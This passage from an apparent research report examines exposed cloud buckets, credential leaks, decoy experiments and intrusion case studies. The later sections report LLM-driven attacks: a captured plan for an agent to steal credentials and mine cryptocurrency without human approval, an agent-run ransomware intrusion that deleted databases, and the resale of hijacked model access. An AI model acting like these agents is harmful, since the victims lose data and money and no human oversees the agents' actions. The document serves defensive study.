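The researchers couldn't identify the owners of 50 leaks, so they notified the storage providers. Only Amazon answered, saying that customers were responsible for fixing such problems.

Keys also leak in many other places, including web pages and public datasets. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found 1,748 working credentials on 9,804 websites, and AWS keys accounted for more than 16% of the exposures. Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked credentials, scanned the public datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. It found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets (Ayrey, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*). Most had already leaked elsewhere, and the people who compiled the datasets had copied them with the rest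 of the data. One key appeared in 1,131 datasets.

These credentials included 3,343 working AWS keys, of which 907 could list buckets. Those 907 keys revealed 8,676 buckets. Some of the buckets blocked all public access, and these held 51.7 terabytes in total. The company checked only the buckets' sizes and settings, not the files in them. An outside scan would have counted the blocked buckets as private or, more likely, missed them entirely, but anyone who searched the datasets could have obtained a key to them.

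### Why a scan's rate is not the rate for all buckets

The security company RedHunt Labs claimed that at least one bucket in seven was probably misconfigured, and published the figure alongside an offer to monitor customers' storage. *Massive Cloud Scan Revealed Thousands of Exposed and Leaky Buckets* describes a scan of about 170,000 targets, drawn from various sources including the company's own database. A stranger could list or retrieve the contents of 23,254 of them, slightly less than one in seven. This rate applies to the company's targets and is weak evidence about buckets in general.

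Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million buckets exist. Of these, 200,000 have names that are easy to guess, and 15% of those buckets are public. The other 800,000 have names that are hard to guess, and 5% of those are public. The true public rate is then 7%. A scanner that finds half of the first group but only 1% of the second will collect 108,000 buckets, of which 15,400 are public. Even with no counting errors, the scan will give a public rate of about 14%, twice the true rate, because it finds a much larger share of the buckets with easily guessed names.

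A scan can also underestimate the share of buckets that are public. If 5% of the easy names and 15% of the hard ones belong to public buckets, the true rate is 13%, but the same scanner will report less than 6%. There is some evidence for this second case, since public buckets in Cable and colleagues' sample were 1.4 times as likely as private ones to have a hard name. Trying ten times as many names of the same kind wouldn't remove the error, because it would mostly make the estimate for easy names more precise.

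The team's counts show that results depend heavily on where the bucket names come from. The team checked all the buckets in the following table in the same way, and the shares are calculated from its counts.

| Source of the names | Existing buckets | Listable by anyone | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratosphere's guesses | 599,016 | 39,846 | 7% |
| The largest collection of DNS records | 773,595 | 95,648 | 12% |
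| Published code | 4,444 | 850 | 19% |
| A web search engine | 16,998 | 4,180 | 25% |
| A commercial index of open buckets | 42,074 | 37,376 | 89% |

None of these is the correct rate. A search engine mainly finds buckets that somebody has linked to, often so that the public can use them. An index of open buckets contains only those that were open when its operator last checked. The DNS records over-represent buckets that people use often and from networks that contribute to the collection. A training bucket that only machines inside the same cloud ever read may not appear in any of these sources, so buckets with checkpoints could be even harder to sample than ordinary ones.

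The overall share of open buckets also depends on the mix of providers. RedHunt Labs' targets were mostly on AWS, where 14% were open. The share was 8% at DigitalOcean, a smaller provider, and 30% at Google Cloud, which supplied only about 5,000 of the targets. If each provider had supplied the same number of targets, at the same rates, the overall share would have been more than one in six. The higher rate at Google Cloud doesn't show that its customers are more careless, because RedHunt Labs may have collected its Google bucket names from places where public buckets are common.

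Nobody outside the providers has a census of buckets, so researchers can't correct for this sort of problem as pollsters do, by using a census to give more weight to groups that are too small in their sample. An estimate of the total based on the overlap between two lists of buckets would not be reliable either, because some buckets are clearly more likely to be listed than others. Biologists sometimes use a similar method to estimate an animal population from how many marked animals turn up in a second catch, but it requires every animal to have about the same chance of being caught.

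RedHunt Labs called every bucket that a stranger could list or read "misconfigured", though some were public on purpose. The company also reported 13,425 exposed secrets, but it doesn't describe testing whether they worked. El Yadmani and colleagues tested the secrets they found and reported 215 that worked. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the first may include secrets that don't work. The teams also searched different files for different kinds of secret, so the difference between the counts doesn't measure false alarms.

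Scans give a reliable minimum for the number of open buckets. If researchers list the contents of 173,000 buckets without credentials, at least that many were open at the time, however the researchers found their names. An owner whose bucket appears in the results also has reason to check it, whatever the overall rate of open buckets is.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Recent figures come mostly from security vendors and give the number of open buckets but not closed ones. In May 2025, Cyble (2025), which sells a search tool for exposed systems, announced more than 200 billion exposed files in over 660,000 buckets at seven providers. A year later, *What's Inside the World's Open Buckets*, which Zukas (2026) wrote for the privacy software vendor Mysterium VPN, reported 19.6 billion files in 535,480 buckets at five providers, based on an index from March 2026.

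The two companies used different indexes, so their counts don't show that 90% of exposed files disappeared in a year. The average bucket held about 300,000 files in the first index and 37,000 in the second. A few very large buckets could account for much of the difference, as could a limit on how many files an index records for each bucket. Even a single index can change abruptly. The one that El Yadmani and colleagues used listed 647,673 open buckets in July 2023 and 416,693 in September. They attribute such changes partly to owners who closed their buckets or asked for them to be removed from the index, while new buckets kept appearing.

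Going by file names, Zukas counted 685,047 credential and key files, 985,645 files of a type that usually holds a database export, and 102,005 virtual machine images. The index only establishes that strangers can list the files, not that they can read them, although Paganini (2026), in *19.6 Billion Files Are Sitting Open on the Internet. No Password Required*, described the whole collection as accessible to anyone with a browser.

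According to Cybersecurity Dive, scans by Tenable, another security company, found sensitive data in nearly one in ten publicly accessible buckets between October 2024 and March 2025. ITPro's *Tenable report shows that organizations are failing to configure storage effectively* gives the figure as 9% and adds that Tenable classed 97% of that data as restricted or confidential. The 9% is close to the 10.6% from 2021, but the two teams defined sensitive data differently, so the similarity may be a coincidence. *One in Five Public-Facing Cloud Storage Buckets Expose Sensitive Data* (Goldman, 2022) reported that researchers at Laminar Labs found personal information in one in five public buckets in 2022, about twice Tenable's share.

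None of these scans has a category for machine-learning artifacts, and no scan published up to October 2026 appears to count model weights, checkpoints or datasets in open buckets. The closest evidence is about servers. 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone* reports that a security researcher found thousands of machine-learning tools that anyone on the internet could use, some of them at large technology companies. The exposed data could include models and training datasets. But these tools were running programs with their own web addresses, so their number doesn't show how often companies leave the same files in a public bucket.

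The existing scans would have missed most such files anyway. El Yadmani and colleagues ignored files of 100 megabytes or more. RedHunt Labs ignored files over 10 megabytes and covered no more than 1,000 files in each bucket. Larkmoor's checkpoints, final weights and vector index would all have been too large for either scan. Its adapter would have been small enough for El Yadmani and colleagues, but was not one of the ten file types they selected. The raw visit notes might have been counted as database exports or ordinary data files, but nothing would have identified them as training data.

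Researchers could count model weights by file name, because several common formats have their own file extensions. The count would be hard to interpret, since many of the files would be copies of models that anyone can download, and a bucket may be public because a research group wants to share its work. Cable and colleagues recognised identical files in different buckets by the fingerprints in the storage service's listings. Researchers could similarly try to separate private models from copies of published ones by comparing fingerprints and sizes with those of known releases. Datasets would be harder to count, because most are in formats that companies also use for invoices, logs and web pages.

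## Decoy experiments: who visits open storage, and how soon

Researchers leave decoy buckets open and log every request to learn whether anyone else finds open storage, which scans can't show. Decoys have no legitimate users, so a visitor must have been searching or have followed a leaked address. Researchers can also change a decoy's name or contents to see whether visitors behave differently. Decoys don't measure how often real owners make the mistake they imitate.

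The most detailed experiment of this kind is the one in APNIC's article. Katherine Izhikevich and colleagues, most of them at the University of California San Diego, ran 232 decoys on Amazon S3, which they called honeybuckets. The first 112 were open for six months from February 2022, and the other 120 for one month from October. (The paper gives the total as eight months, but the two runs add up to seven.)

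### Which names drew visitors

The first run tested how visitors find buckets. The researchers named 48 decoys after eight companies, universities and government bodies, adding one of six ordinary words to each name. They took twelve more names from the lists built into three free guessing tools, and chose another four that none of the tools would try. Eight others contained words about cryptocurrency, or words suggesting sensitive or harmless contents. The remaining 40 were random 16-character strings, which nobody could realistically guess. The researchers leaked 20 of these strings in places including public code, a tweet and DNS lookups, and kept the other 20 secret.

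Over the six months, 6,567 internet addresses sent requests to the decoys.

| What the name referred to | Average number of addresses per bucket |
|---|---|
| Companies | 195 |
| Universities | 134 |
| Government bodies | 100 |
| Harmless contents | 75 |
| Sensitive contents | 44 |
| Cryptocurrencies | 28 |
| Nothing (random, but leaked) | 6 |

The companies' lead depends on Tesla. The six decoys named after it drew about 314 addresses each, while the twelve named after the other two companies drew 118 each, slightly fewer than the 123 for universities. These figures come from the paper's counts for individual buckets, which differ slightly from its averages. The run shows that visitors look for particular organisations, but it is weaker evidence that they prefer companies in general.

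The added word also made a difference, as one of the six attracted far fewer visitors than the rest. The eight buckets with that word drew 38 addresses between them, while each of the other words drew at least 1,190, counting an address once for every bucket it visited. Many visitors probably work from similar word lists, so a name that isn't on them gets little attention. Using an unlisted word helps an owner somewhat, but only until somebody adds it to a list.

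APNIC's article goes too far in concluding that visitors find buckets by guessing and not through leaked addresses. The leaked random names drew visits from about six addresses each, and those visitors can hardly have guessed the names. The leaks were also very small. One was a single tweet from a new account, and another was an email draft that the researchers never sent. If Larkmoor's handbook pages had loaded their pictures from a bucket for years, many more people could have seen its address.

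For the second run, the researchers named two decoys after each of 60 large American companies. Half of the companies had a vulnerability disclosure programme, a published procedure for outsiders to report security faults, sometimes for a reward. Decoys named after these companies drew an average of 17.8 addresses in the month, compared with 10.8 for the others. Those named after technology companies drew the most, at 28.2. Disclosure programmes don't seem to explain this, since only five of the eight technology companies had one, while all the healthcare companies had one and their decoys drew 16.2. A company's rank by revenue made no difference.

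A few famous names again account for much of the traffic. Two decoys named after American Express drew about 140 addresses each, and without them the average for companies with a programme falls to about 13.6. The researchers' statistical test compares ranks, so a few extreme values can't have produced the result alone. The cause is less clear. Rewards may attract people who look for faults in the hope of being paid, or companies with more to protect may be more likely to start a programme. If the first explanation is right, some of the extra visitors believe they are helping the company.

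### What visitors did with the files

Most visitors did not try to download anything. The first run recorded 12,233 pairs of a bucket and a visiting address. In 7,246 of these, the visitor only checked that the bucket existed, and in another 3,551 the visitor only listed its contents. More than 700 addresses tried to download something, though many attempts failed.

Every bucket in the first run held the same nine files, all fake or harmless. They included a list of clients with invented social security numbers, several email archives, a private key for logging in to servers and a cryptocurrency wallet. Visitors downloaded the client list most often, 160 times from 88 addresses. They downloaded the private key 117 times and an empty text file 112 times, each from 53 addresses. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the files. Someone choosing files by value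 would want the key more than the empty file, so many of the downloads probably came from software that took whatever it could.

None of the nine resembled a model or a training dataset, and all were easy to download. A program that collects every small file it finds might still skip a 14-gigabyte one. The study therefore provides no evidence about interest in weights. It is also old for this purpose, since both runs ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

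The first set of decoys allowed uploads, and visitors from more than 100 addresses added files. Of the 206 files they left, 188 were empty, presumably to test whether uploading worked. Only two were warnings that the bucket was public. Four were malicious, and copies of them were found in 16 buckets. Some of these contained code that would have given the uploader control of any machine that ran it. This is a risk for buckets that hold training code or model files, because other machines may load those files automatically.

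The paper's summary also mentions visitors deleting files, but its results include only one attempt to delete a planted file. That attempt came 134 days after the start, and the bucket's permissions blocked it.

### Visitors who tried to enter a server

A download doesn't show why someone wanted the file. In the first run, 27 visitors identified themselves with an AWS account, and three had user names suggesting an interest in finding security faults. Almost all the others were anonymous. About two thirds of the IP addresses belonged to three networks. Two of these have a reputation for fraud, but security researchers could also be renting servers there.

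The second run gave visitors a chance to use someone else's login details, which would be hard to excuse. Each bucket held encrypted files of fake financial data and one readable document, supposedly written by a contractor. The document gave a contact address and login details for a server said to hold the key to the encrypted files. The researchers ran the server themselves and made sure that no password worked.

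They also changed the file names and the password every hour. If one address listed a bucket at noon and another later asked for a file by its noon name without listing anything, the two addresses probably belonged to the same person or to people sharing information. This matching suggested that 94.6% of visitors used only one address and that one visitor used 45.

The document was downloaded from 182 addresses, but only one person wrote to the listed contact. That person warned the supposed contractor about the open bucket, asked for a reward and sent three more messages insisting on it. Eight visitors tried the login details more than 3,000 times in total. According to the instructions, each user had to add a personal three-digit number to the password. Three of the eight tried all thousand possibilities, so they must have read the document closely enough to understand that the number was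 missing.

One of these three came back a day after first listing a bucket and asked for a file whose name had since changed. Within ten seconds, the visitor listed the bucket again from another address. The visitor then downloaded the new document from yet another address and tried the server about five minutes later.

Izhikevich and colleagues count all eight as malicious, because trying somebody else's password on an unknown server is wrong, and in most countries illegal, whatever the motive. That is reasonable, but not all eight were criminals in the usual sense. One used the network of a company that sells security tests. Another used the network of a financial company named on one of the decoys, and may have been an employee looking into it. The other six could have been anybody. The experiment does show that some visitors read what they find and use it to try to get into other systems,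 so an open bucket can endanger systems that have nothing to do with storage.

### How soon the first visitor arrives

The first visitor to any of the 112 decoys listed a bucket's contents within 40 minutes. In an earlier experiment, in October 2020, Cable and colleagues, who built the Stratosphere scanner, set up 35 identically named decoys at each of Amazon, Google and Alibaba, and the first requests came within 24 hours.

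These times are for the quickest of a hundred decoys, so they are a poor guide to a typical one. The Stratosphere decoys received 563 requests by January 2021, or about five each. Those on Amazon received more than four times as many as those on either of the other two providers, so results from S3 alone, like the honeybucket study's, may exaggerate how much searching happens elsewhere. Nobody tried to write to the Stratosphere decoys, although anyone could have, and a visitor seemed to be looking at the files by hand in only two cases.

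Downloads came later. In the first honeybucket run, the earliest successful download was after 27 days. The average time to a bucket's first download was 78 days, and visitors took nothing from some groups of buckets.

Orca Security's *2023 Honeypotting in the Cloud Report* (2023) gives much shorter times. The company, which sells cloud-security software, reported that its S3 decoy got its first visit after about an hour and that somebody used the access key inside after about eight. A key left in public code on GitHub was used after two minutes. Orca ran the experiment for six months with nine kinds of cloud resource and left clues to lead people to them (TechTarget, 2023). The clues may explain part of the difference, and so may the use of access keys as bait, since software can find and test a key automatically.

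If Larkmoor opened its training bucket by mistake for an afternoon, a stranger who guessed the bucket's name might well list the checkpoints. Judging by these experiments, a stranger would be much less likely to download them before evening. An access key in the same bucket would be a more urgent problem.

### What the providers noticed

AWS notified Izhikevich and colleagues about four of their 232 open buckets. One notice, nine days into the second run, covered two buckets. The reports the researchers could trace came from people who had noticed the buckets, not from automatic checks. In one case, two employees of a technology company complained to AWS about a bucket with their company's name. In another, an outsider told a healthcare company about two buckets, and the company's security staff contacted AWS.

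The count is slightly unfair to AWS because the researchers encrypted the fake financial data in the second run to avoid setting off alarms. But the client lists in the first run were unencrypted, and at most two of the four buckets could have come from that run. Cable and colleagues waited four months for AWS to warn them about their decoys and never heard from Google or Alibaba.

All this happened between 2020 and 2022, before AWS began blocking public access to new buckets by default, and the providers may watch old buckets more closely now. Even so, owners would be unwise to assume that nothing is open because their provider hasn't warned them.

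### Decoys that imitate AI services

More recent decoys imitate AI systems instead of storage. In 2026, the security company Symantec ran one that looked like a language model left on the internet without a password. It received more than 127,000 external requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. Most visitors were looking for models they could use, trying stolen keys or checking for exposed configuration files.

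One group sent the decoy complete instructions for an agent-driven intrusion, apparently believing that a real model would carry them out. The agent was to look for new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The model's owner would have paid for the computing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) notes that the decoy didn't run the attackers' tools, so Symantec learned their plans but not what they achieved. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* adds that Symantec didn't say how many separate attackers or victims there were.

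Other decoys have recorded similar searches. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* (2026) describes a campaign that tried to make AI servers connect to machines the attackers controlled, with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas. GreyNoise suspected that this campaign might be the work of security researchers pushing the limits of acceptable testing. In a second campaign, two addresses sent simple questions tens of thousands of times to find out which models would answer. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* (2026) puts the total at more than 91,000 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* (2026) reports tens of thousands of probes between February and June 2026 that checked whether a server was running and which models it offered.

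These decoys are good evidence that people search for AI systems on a large scale, but none of them tested storage or offered visitors a choice between model files and anything else. The visitors mostly wanted stolen access to models, which doesn't require copying the weights. In the published accounts of the plan Symantec captured, the agent was supposed to steal databases and credentials, with no mention of model files.

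Servers are much easier to find than buckets, so the difference between 127,000 requests to one AI decoy server and 563 requests to 105 buckets doesn't show that intruders care more about AI than about storage.

### The missing comparison

No decoy experiment published up to October 2026 appears to have compared visitors' interest in model-like files with their interest in other files, although a small one could easily have escaped notice. *Let Them Steal* (2026) lists decoys from machine-learning research, but those are meant to detect or mislead someone who copies a model by collecting its answers. According to *Picky Attackers*, most experiments with decoy computers have only observed what happened, without changing one feature at a time. Some small experiments have compared decoys directly. For example, SANS Internet Storm Center's *AWS Deployment Risks* (2024) added a second web decoy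 on Azure and compared sixteen days of requests to each, to find out whether requests for AWS credential files were aimed at AWS customers.

A similar test for storage would need only harmless dummy files. Some would have the names and formats of model weights but contain random numbers. Others would look like customer records, backups or access keys, but the people would be invented and the keys would open nothing. A last group, with dull names, would serve as the control.

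Size is the main difficulty, because real weights are large and real keys are tiny. If visitors ignored a 14-gigabyte model and took a one-kilobyte key, the researchers couldn't tell whether they preferred keys or small downloads. Each type should therefore come in several sizes, with files of equal size for direct comparisons. The logs should record how much of each file a visitor downloaded, since a partial download also shows interest. The honeybucket team gave its planted document a name that came first alphabetically so that visitors would see it at the top of the list. A fair test would also need to put each type at the top equally often.

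A decoy bucket with an obvious machine-learning name would attract people who were already looking for models, and researchers could learn little about other visitors from their choices. Researchers should assign contents to bucket names at random, and test separately whether machine-learning names bring more visitors. Invented company names would avoid trademark problems but draw little traffic, so asking real organisations to lend their names would be better. Researchers should also spread the decoys over several providers.

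Visitors who download everything show no preference, so the result would depend on those who choose. Suppose each of them takes either a model-like file or a customer file of the same size. If they have no preference, about half will take each. The researchers would need about 194 such visitors to have an 80% chance of detecting a true split of 60 to 40 at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. In the first honeybucket run, 88 addresses downloaded the most popular file. If half of those belonged to people who were choosing, the same set-up would attract 44 of them in six months, and the study would need nearly 500 decoys to attract 194 in that time. More attractive names would reduce the number of decoys needed, since more than a third of the original decoys had random names.

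Security researchers would be among the visitors, and they may well be more curious about exposed models than criminals are. The study could therefore report its results separately for visitors who tried a planted key, as the honeybucket study did with its server. It should tell the providers in advance and block uploads so that nobody can use the decoys to distribute malicious files.

Even a large study of this kind would cover only people who search from outside. To learn what an intruder with a stolen key prefers, researchers could leak a key to an isolated account containing only dummy buckets and record which ones the intruder opens and in what order. Orca's results suggest that somebody would try the key within hours.

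## Intrusion reports: what attackers look for first

Reports of real intrusions are the closest substitute for an experiment with a leaked key. An investigator with good records can work out what an intruder listed, what they opened first and what they took. Listing takes almost no effort, so it shows little about what the intruder wanted. The first files opened are better evidence, because the intruder has usually seen some alternatives by then. What an intruder takes also depends on what the stolen key allowed and how soon somebody stopped them.

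### Eight minutes to administrator access

On 28 November 2025, Sysdig, which sells cloud-security software, observed an intruder taking over an AWS account. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) reports that the intruder got in with credentials from public buckets. The buckets held data for retrieval-augmented generation, the method Larkmoor's assistant uses to find passages in its handbooks. Their names followed patterns common among AI tools, and Brucato and Clark say that the intruder had searched for such names. They don't explain how they know this, and the search would have taken place outside the victim's account.

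The names may have led the intruder to the buckets, but the intruder got into the account with a credential. It belonged to a user that the victim had probably created so that small programs could call AI models automatically. That user could read settings across much of the account and replace the code of some of those programs.

| Stage | What the intruder did | What the owner could have noticed |
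|---|---|---|
| Entry | Used a working test credential from a public bucket | A key meant for a few automatic tasks asking about everything else |
| Listing | Listed secrets, storage, databases, machines and AI services | A burst of listing requests across many services |
| First attempts | Tried to take on roles with administrative names | A run of refusals |
| Administrator access | Rewrote a program that had administrator rights, so that it created a new key for an administrator | Changed code and a new administrator key |
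| Collection | Gathered secrets, settings, logs, program code and internal data from buckets | One user reading secrets in many services |
| Model use | Ran nine AI models at the victim's expense | Requests to models that nobody in the company uses |
| Computing | Started an expensive machine with graphics processors | A type of machine the company had never rented |

The eight minutes run from the theft of the credential to the successful run of the rewritten program. That program listed every user in the account, with their permissions and the number of keys each had. For storage, it listed only the first five buckets and no more than three files in each. Fifteen file names are too few to find a particular model except by luck, so the intruder was mainly interested in users at this point.

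The intruder looked for models, and the AI services they listed included the victim's custom models and training jobs. Brucato and Clark don't mention weights among the data the intruder later collected, but they also don't describe the "internal data" from the buckets in detail. The intruder used ready-made models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, Amazon and Cohere. Before running them, the intruder checked whether the account recorded requests to models, and found that it didn't.

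A checkpoint appears only once in Sysdig's report, in a set-up script for the rented machine. The script would have copied a checkpoint from a bucket, if there was one, and started a training run, which is weak evidence that the intruder was interested in the victim's weights. The script also relied on training code at an address that doesn't exist, so a language model had probably invented parts of it. The machine cost $32.77 an hour, and the intruder shut it down after five minutes, at a cost of less than three dollars. Sysdig couldn't tell whether the intruder wanted to train a model or resell the machine's time.

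Other traces suggest that a language model helped throughout. The intruder tried to enter accounts whose numbers were just digits in ascending or descending order, as a model might write for an example, and named one session after an AI assistant. Sysdig counts 19 identities in the attack by counting 14 sessions separately, but the intruder used six roles and five users, so 11 is a better measure of how far they had spread.

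AWS replied that its services had worked as designed and that misconfigured buckets had led to the compromise. That is fair but incomplete. A public bucket would have exposed only its own contents if it had not contained a key, and the intruder became an administrator through permissions unrelated to storage. The victim was also responsible for those permissions, but closing the buckets would not have fixed them.

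### An AI-related name on a new server

METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, disclosed a breach that may have begun with a similar search. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a rented server behind a Google login. The researcher had used an AI tool to write the server's software, and a fault in that software turned off the login without warning, leaving the server open to the internet for several days.

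METR suspects that the attacker had searched lists of newly registered websites for names with words related to language models or agents. These lists come from open logs where organisations publish the encryption certificates they issue to websites. The suspected search was for website names, not bucket names, so it isn't direct evidence about storage, but it shows the same weakness as bucket names that leak through DNS records.

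After finding the server, the attacker asked an agent for the key it used to reach its model provider. Over the next three weeks, they used the key to run publicly available models, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits that the provider had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations use models heavily and produce many errors, and because it couldn't set a spending limit on the key.

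METR tests other companies' models and doesn't report that the server held any weights, so the case doesn't show that attackers ignore weights. It supports the narrower point that somebody was probably looking for AI systems by name and wanted the access key from one of them.

A second group targeted METR in May. After a tip-off, METR concluded that these attackers were after money and might be looking for access to frontier models. They used agents to search its public systems for faults, tried stolen passwords and attempted to trick staff. At the time, one of METR's services had a fault that let outsiders read unpublished evaluation data, including some from non-public models. The attackers tried this service in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the fault or read the data. An independent researcher found the fault and reported it for a reward. The attackers probably never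 knew they could reach the data, so this should not be counted as a dataset that they saw and left alone.

### An agent that saw model files and opened credentials

In July 2026, Sysdig published a case in which the intruder could see both kinds of file. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) is named after the operator behind the attack, which Clark calls the first documented case of ransomware driven by a language model from beginning to end.

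The agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, on a server exposed to the internet. It first searched the server for AI provider keys, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and database passwords. It then copied the application's database, which contained more credentials, and looked for other systems on the same network. One was a self-hosted object store that still had its default password, so the agent could log in.

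The agent listed all the buckets, which contained application data, backups, machine-learning artifacts and infrastructure state. Infrastructure state is a set-up tool's record of the machines and services it has created, and it often includes passwords and keys in readable form. The agent then listed the files in every bucket, giving priority to the infrastructure state and a bucket of internal configuration. From the configuration bucket, it downloaded two files whose names suggested they held credentials, and one contained an access key. Clark reports no download of a model or dataset.

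The intruder could read model files and credentials stored side by side, and it opened the credentials. No other published case comes as close to testing which of the two attackers prefer, a comparison that decoy experiments have not made. But this is one case, and nobody controlled for file size. Sysdig doesn't describe what was in the machine-learning bucket, so the files may not have looked worth opening. The same operator later used ENCFORGE, ransomware built to destroy AI models, so this one choice doesn't show that it had no interest in them.

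After this the agent attacked its real target, a company's production server with a database and a configuration service. It encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted whole databases and left a ransom demand. It never saved the encryption key, so paying would not have brought the data back. According to a comment in its code, the agent had copied the data elsewhere before deleting it, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

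Sysdig also doesn't know where the agent got the administrator's password for that database, and did not see it among the credentials from the first server. So the key from the configuration bucket, which was the first thing the agent looked for in storage, may not have helped in the attack that followed.

### Was the first server a decoy?

Clark's wording suggests that the server was a decoy. He writes that the agent saved the stolen credentials inside a "jail", an enclosure that separates a program from the rest of a machine, and that it reacted to "planted" text. Companies don't normally leave messages for intruders on their working servers. Sysdig also had copies of the programs the agent sent to the server and could see what the agent saw in return. But Clark never calls the server a decoy in the report, and elsewhere he describes it as though it were an ordinary compromised machine.

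If the first server was a decoy, Sysdig had decided which buckets the agent would find and what to call them. The agent still chose among them, but the researchers may have put more effort into the bait they expected intruders to take. A decoy would also explain the report's detail better than luck, since few victims keep such complete records. For the second server, Sysdig relied on programs it had captured at the first, so it knows more about what the agent tried there than about what the victim lost.

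### How much the agent decided for itself

Sysdig gives four reasons to believe that a language model ran the operation. The most persuasive is how quickly the agent corrected its mistakes. When a login failed, it tested two possible causes and, 31 seconds after the failure, sent a 15-line program that fixed the right one. A person could hardly have read the error, understood it and written the program in that time. A fixed script could have been as fast, but whoever wrote it would have had to anticipate this fault, and the agent made similarly specific corrections elsewhere.

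The agent's programs were also full of comments explaining their purpose, such as which databases would bring the best return if destroyed. Language models routinely write comments like these, while people rarely do in code they will use only once. The comments are therefore good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that no person was involved, because a person can ask a model for a program and then run it.

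The planted text could be the strongest argument. According to Clark, in sessions weeks apart, the agent did something that made sense only if it had understood the text, which an ordinary scanner would not do. But Clark doesn't disclose the text or the agent's response, presumably so that Sysdig can use the method again, and outsiders therefore can't check his account.

Clark's fourth argument is very weak. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note appears as an example in much technical documentation, so a model might have reproduced it from its training data. But the address is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and the operator might own it. Clark admits he can't tell which explanation is right.

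This and the more than 600 separate programs the agent sent make a good case that a language model carried out the steps and chose many of them. They don't establish who chose the victim. Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions, and somebody may have supplied the database password. If the instructions also told the agent to collect credentials first, the order in which it opened files reflects the operator's priorities. Otherwise, the order would reflect what the model had learned about how intrusions usually go.

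Google's researchers were more cautious than Sysdig. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that they had not observed any fully autonomous attack pipeline in use against real targets in their review of the second quarter of 2026. The review also describes an attacker who gave a set of agents a prompt and some written playbooks. Here too, the agents collected credentials, taking thousands in under six hours while solving technical problems and changing their internet addresses without an operator. That description would fit much of what Sysdig saw, so the disagreement may be mostly about what counts as "fully" autonomous.

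### Listing everything and taking nothing

In May 2024, an intruder searched the AWS accounts of several organisations and apparently took nothing. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found the activity while reviewing a customer's records, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Tales from the cloud trenches* (2024). The intruder was probably using leaked long-lived access keys. In one account they tried to list stored secrets and archive storage, which companies often use for backups. In another they listed the buckets and then the objects in every bucket they could. They sent the same requests to 17 regions in less than a minute, so the requests must have been automated.

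Datadog saw no attempt to read a secret or download an object. The owner had turned on logging for individual objects, which would have recorded any downloads. Datadog suggests that the intruder may have been surveying many accounts before deciding which were worth robbing, or checking what each key could do in order to set a price for it.

A third possibility is that the intruder listed the buckets as part of a general inventory and was really after the AI models. Lacework, another security company, also analyzed the campaign and recorded requests suggesting that the intruder was interested in Amazon's service for running such models. Datadog added this to its own account but didn't claim to have seen it. An owner who found only the bucket requests in the logs could easily have concluded that somebody was after the company's data.

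### The trade in stolen model access

Stolen model access has since become a business. Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, described it in a November 2026 report. Mandiant had dealt with several cases that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes the report as saying that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in individual cases and totalled $1 million at some organisations. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* says that costs can reach six digits in six minutes, but the report refers to hours. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* reports that Google's Jamie Collier told journalists his team had seen only a few such incidents at the start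 of 2026 and was now watching an ecosystem emerge.

Some groups break into accounts, and others resell the access. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes Jet Night, a service that offers unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. One of its suppliers used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly a million dollars. Jet Night would need some 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in that much. Criminals evidently earn far less from this trade than their victims lose, so the size of the bills is a poor guide to how attractive the trade is. Its main advantage is that the seller doesn't need to find a buyer for one particular company's data.

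Most of these intrusions began with a stolen cloud credential. Once inside, the attackers looked for more credentials in code and databases. In one case, the intruder searched a company's data tables for passwords and sensitive columns, and used its cloud storage in ways that Google's researchers associate with data theft. An intruder who came for the models may therefore also take data, even if the victim notices only the cloud bill.

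In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had not been using the cloud provider's AI services, and the intruders switched them on with the stolen keys. This limits how much AI-related names can matter. A company with no models or training data, and nothing in its buckets that suggests AI, can still lose money this way if its keys can be used to turn the service on.

ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes an earlier Mandiant case in which an intruder entered a company's Google Cloud account using a GitHub access token that a developer had accidentally exposed. The intruder switched on an AI service, started powerful machines and set up their own publicly reachable gateway to AI models. They also searched the company's database tables for more keys. Later they built a retrieval system on the company's data and requested a larger quota of graphics processors.

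In that account, the intruder began computing before searching for credentials, and also used the victim's data on the victim's own machines. An alarm triggered only by large downloads would not have detected this.

CrowdStrike, another security company, investigated a simpler case in May 2026. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes an intruder with a long-lived access key who first checked what the key allowed. The cloud service refused the intruder's first requests to its AI models. The intruder then obtained temporary credentials and wider permissions, and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service slowed them down. A reseller seemed to be passing many of these requests through the account for paying customers.

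CrowdStrike found that 16% of the techniques it matched to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue over a year were ways of gaining access to AI models. The catalogue covers only attacks on AI systems, so the figure doesn't measure how common stolen model access is compared with theft of customer records.

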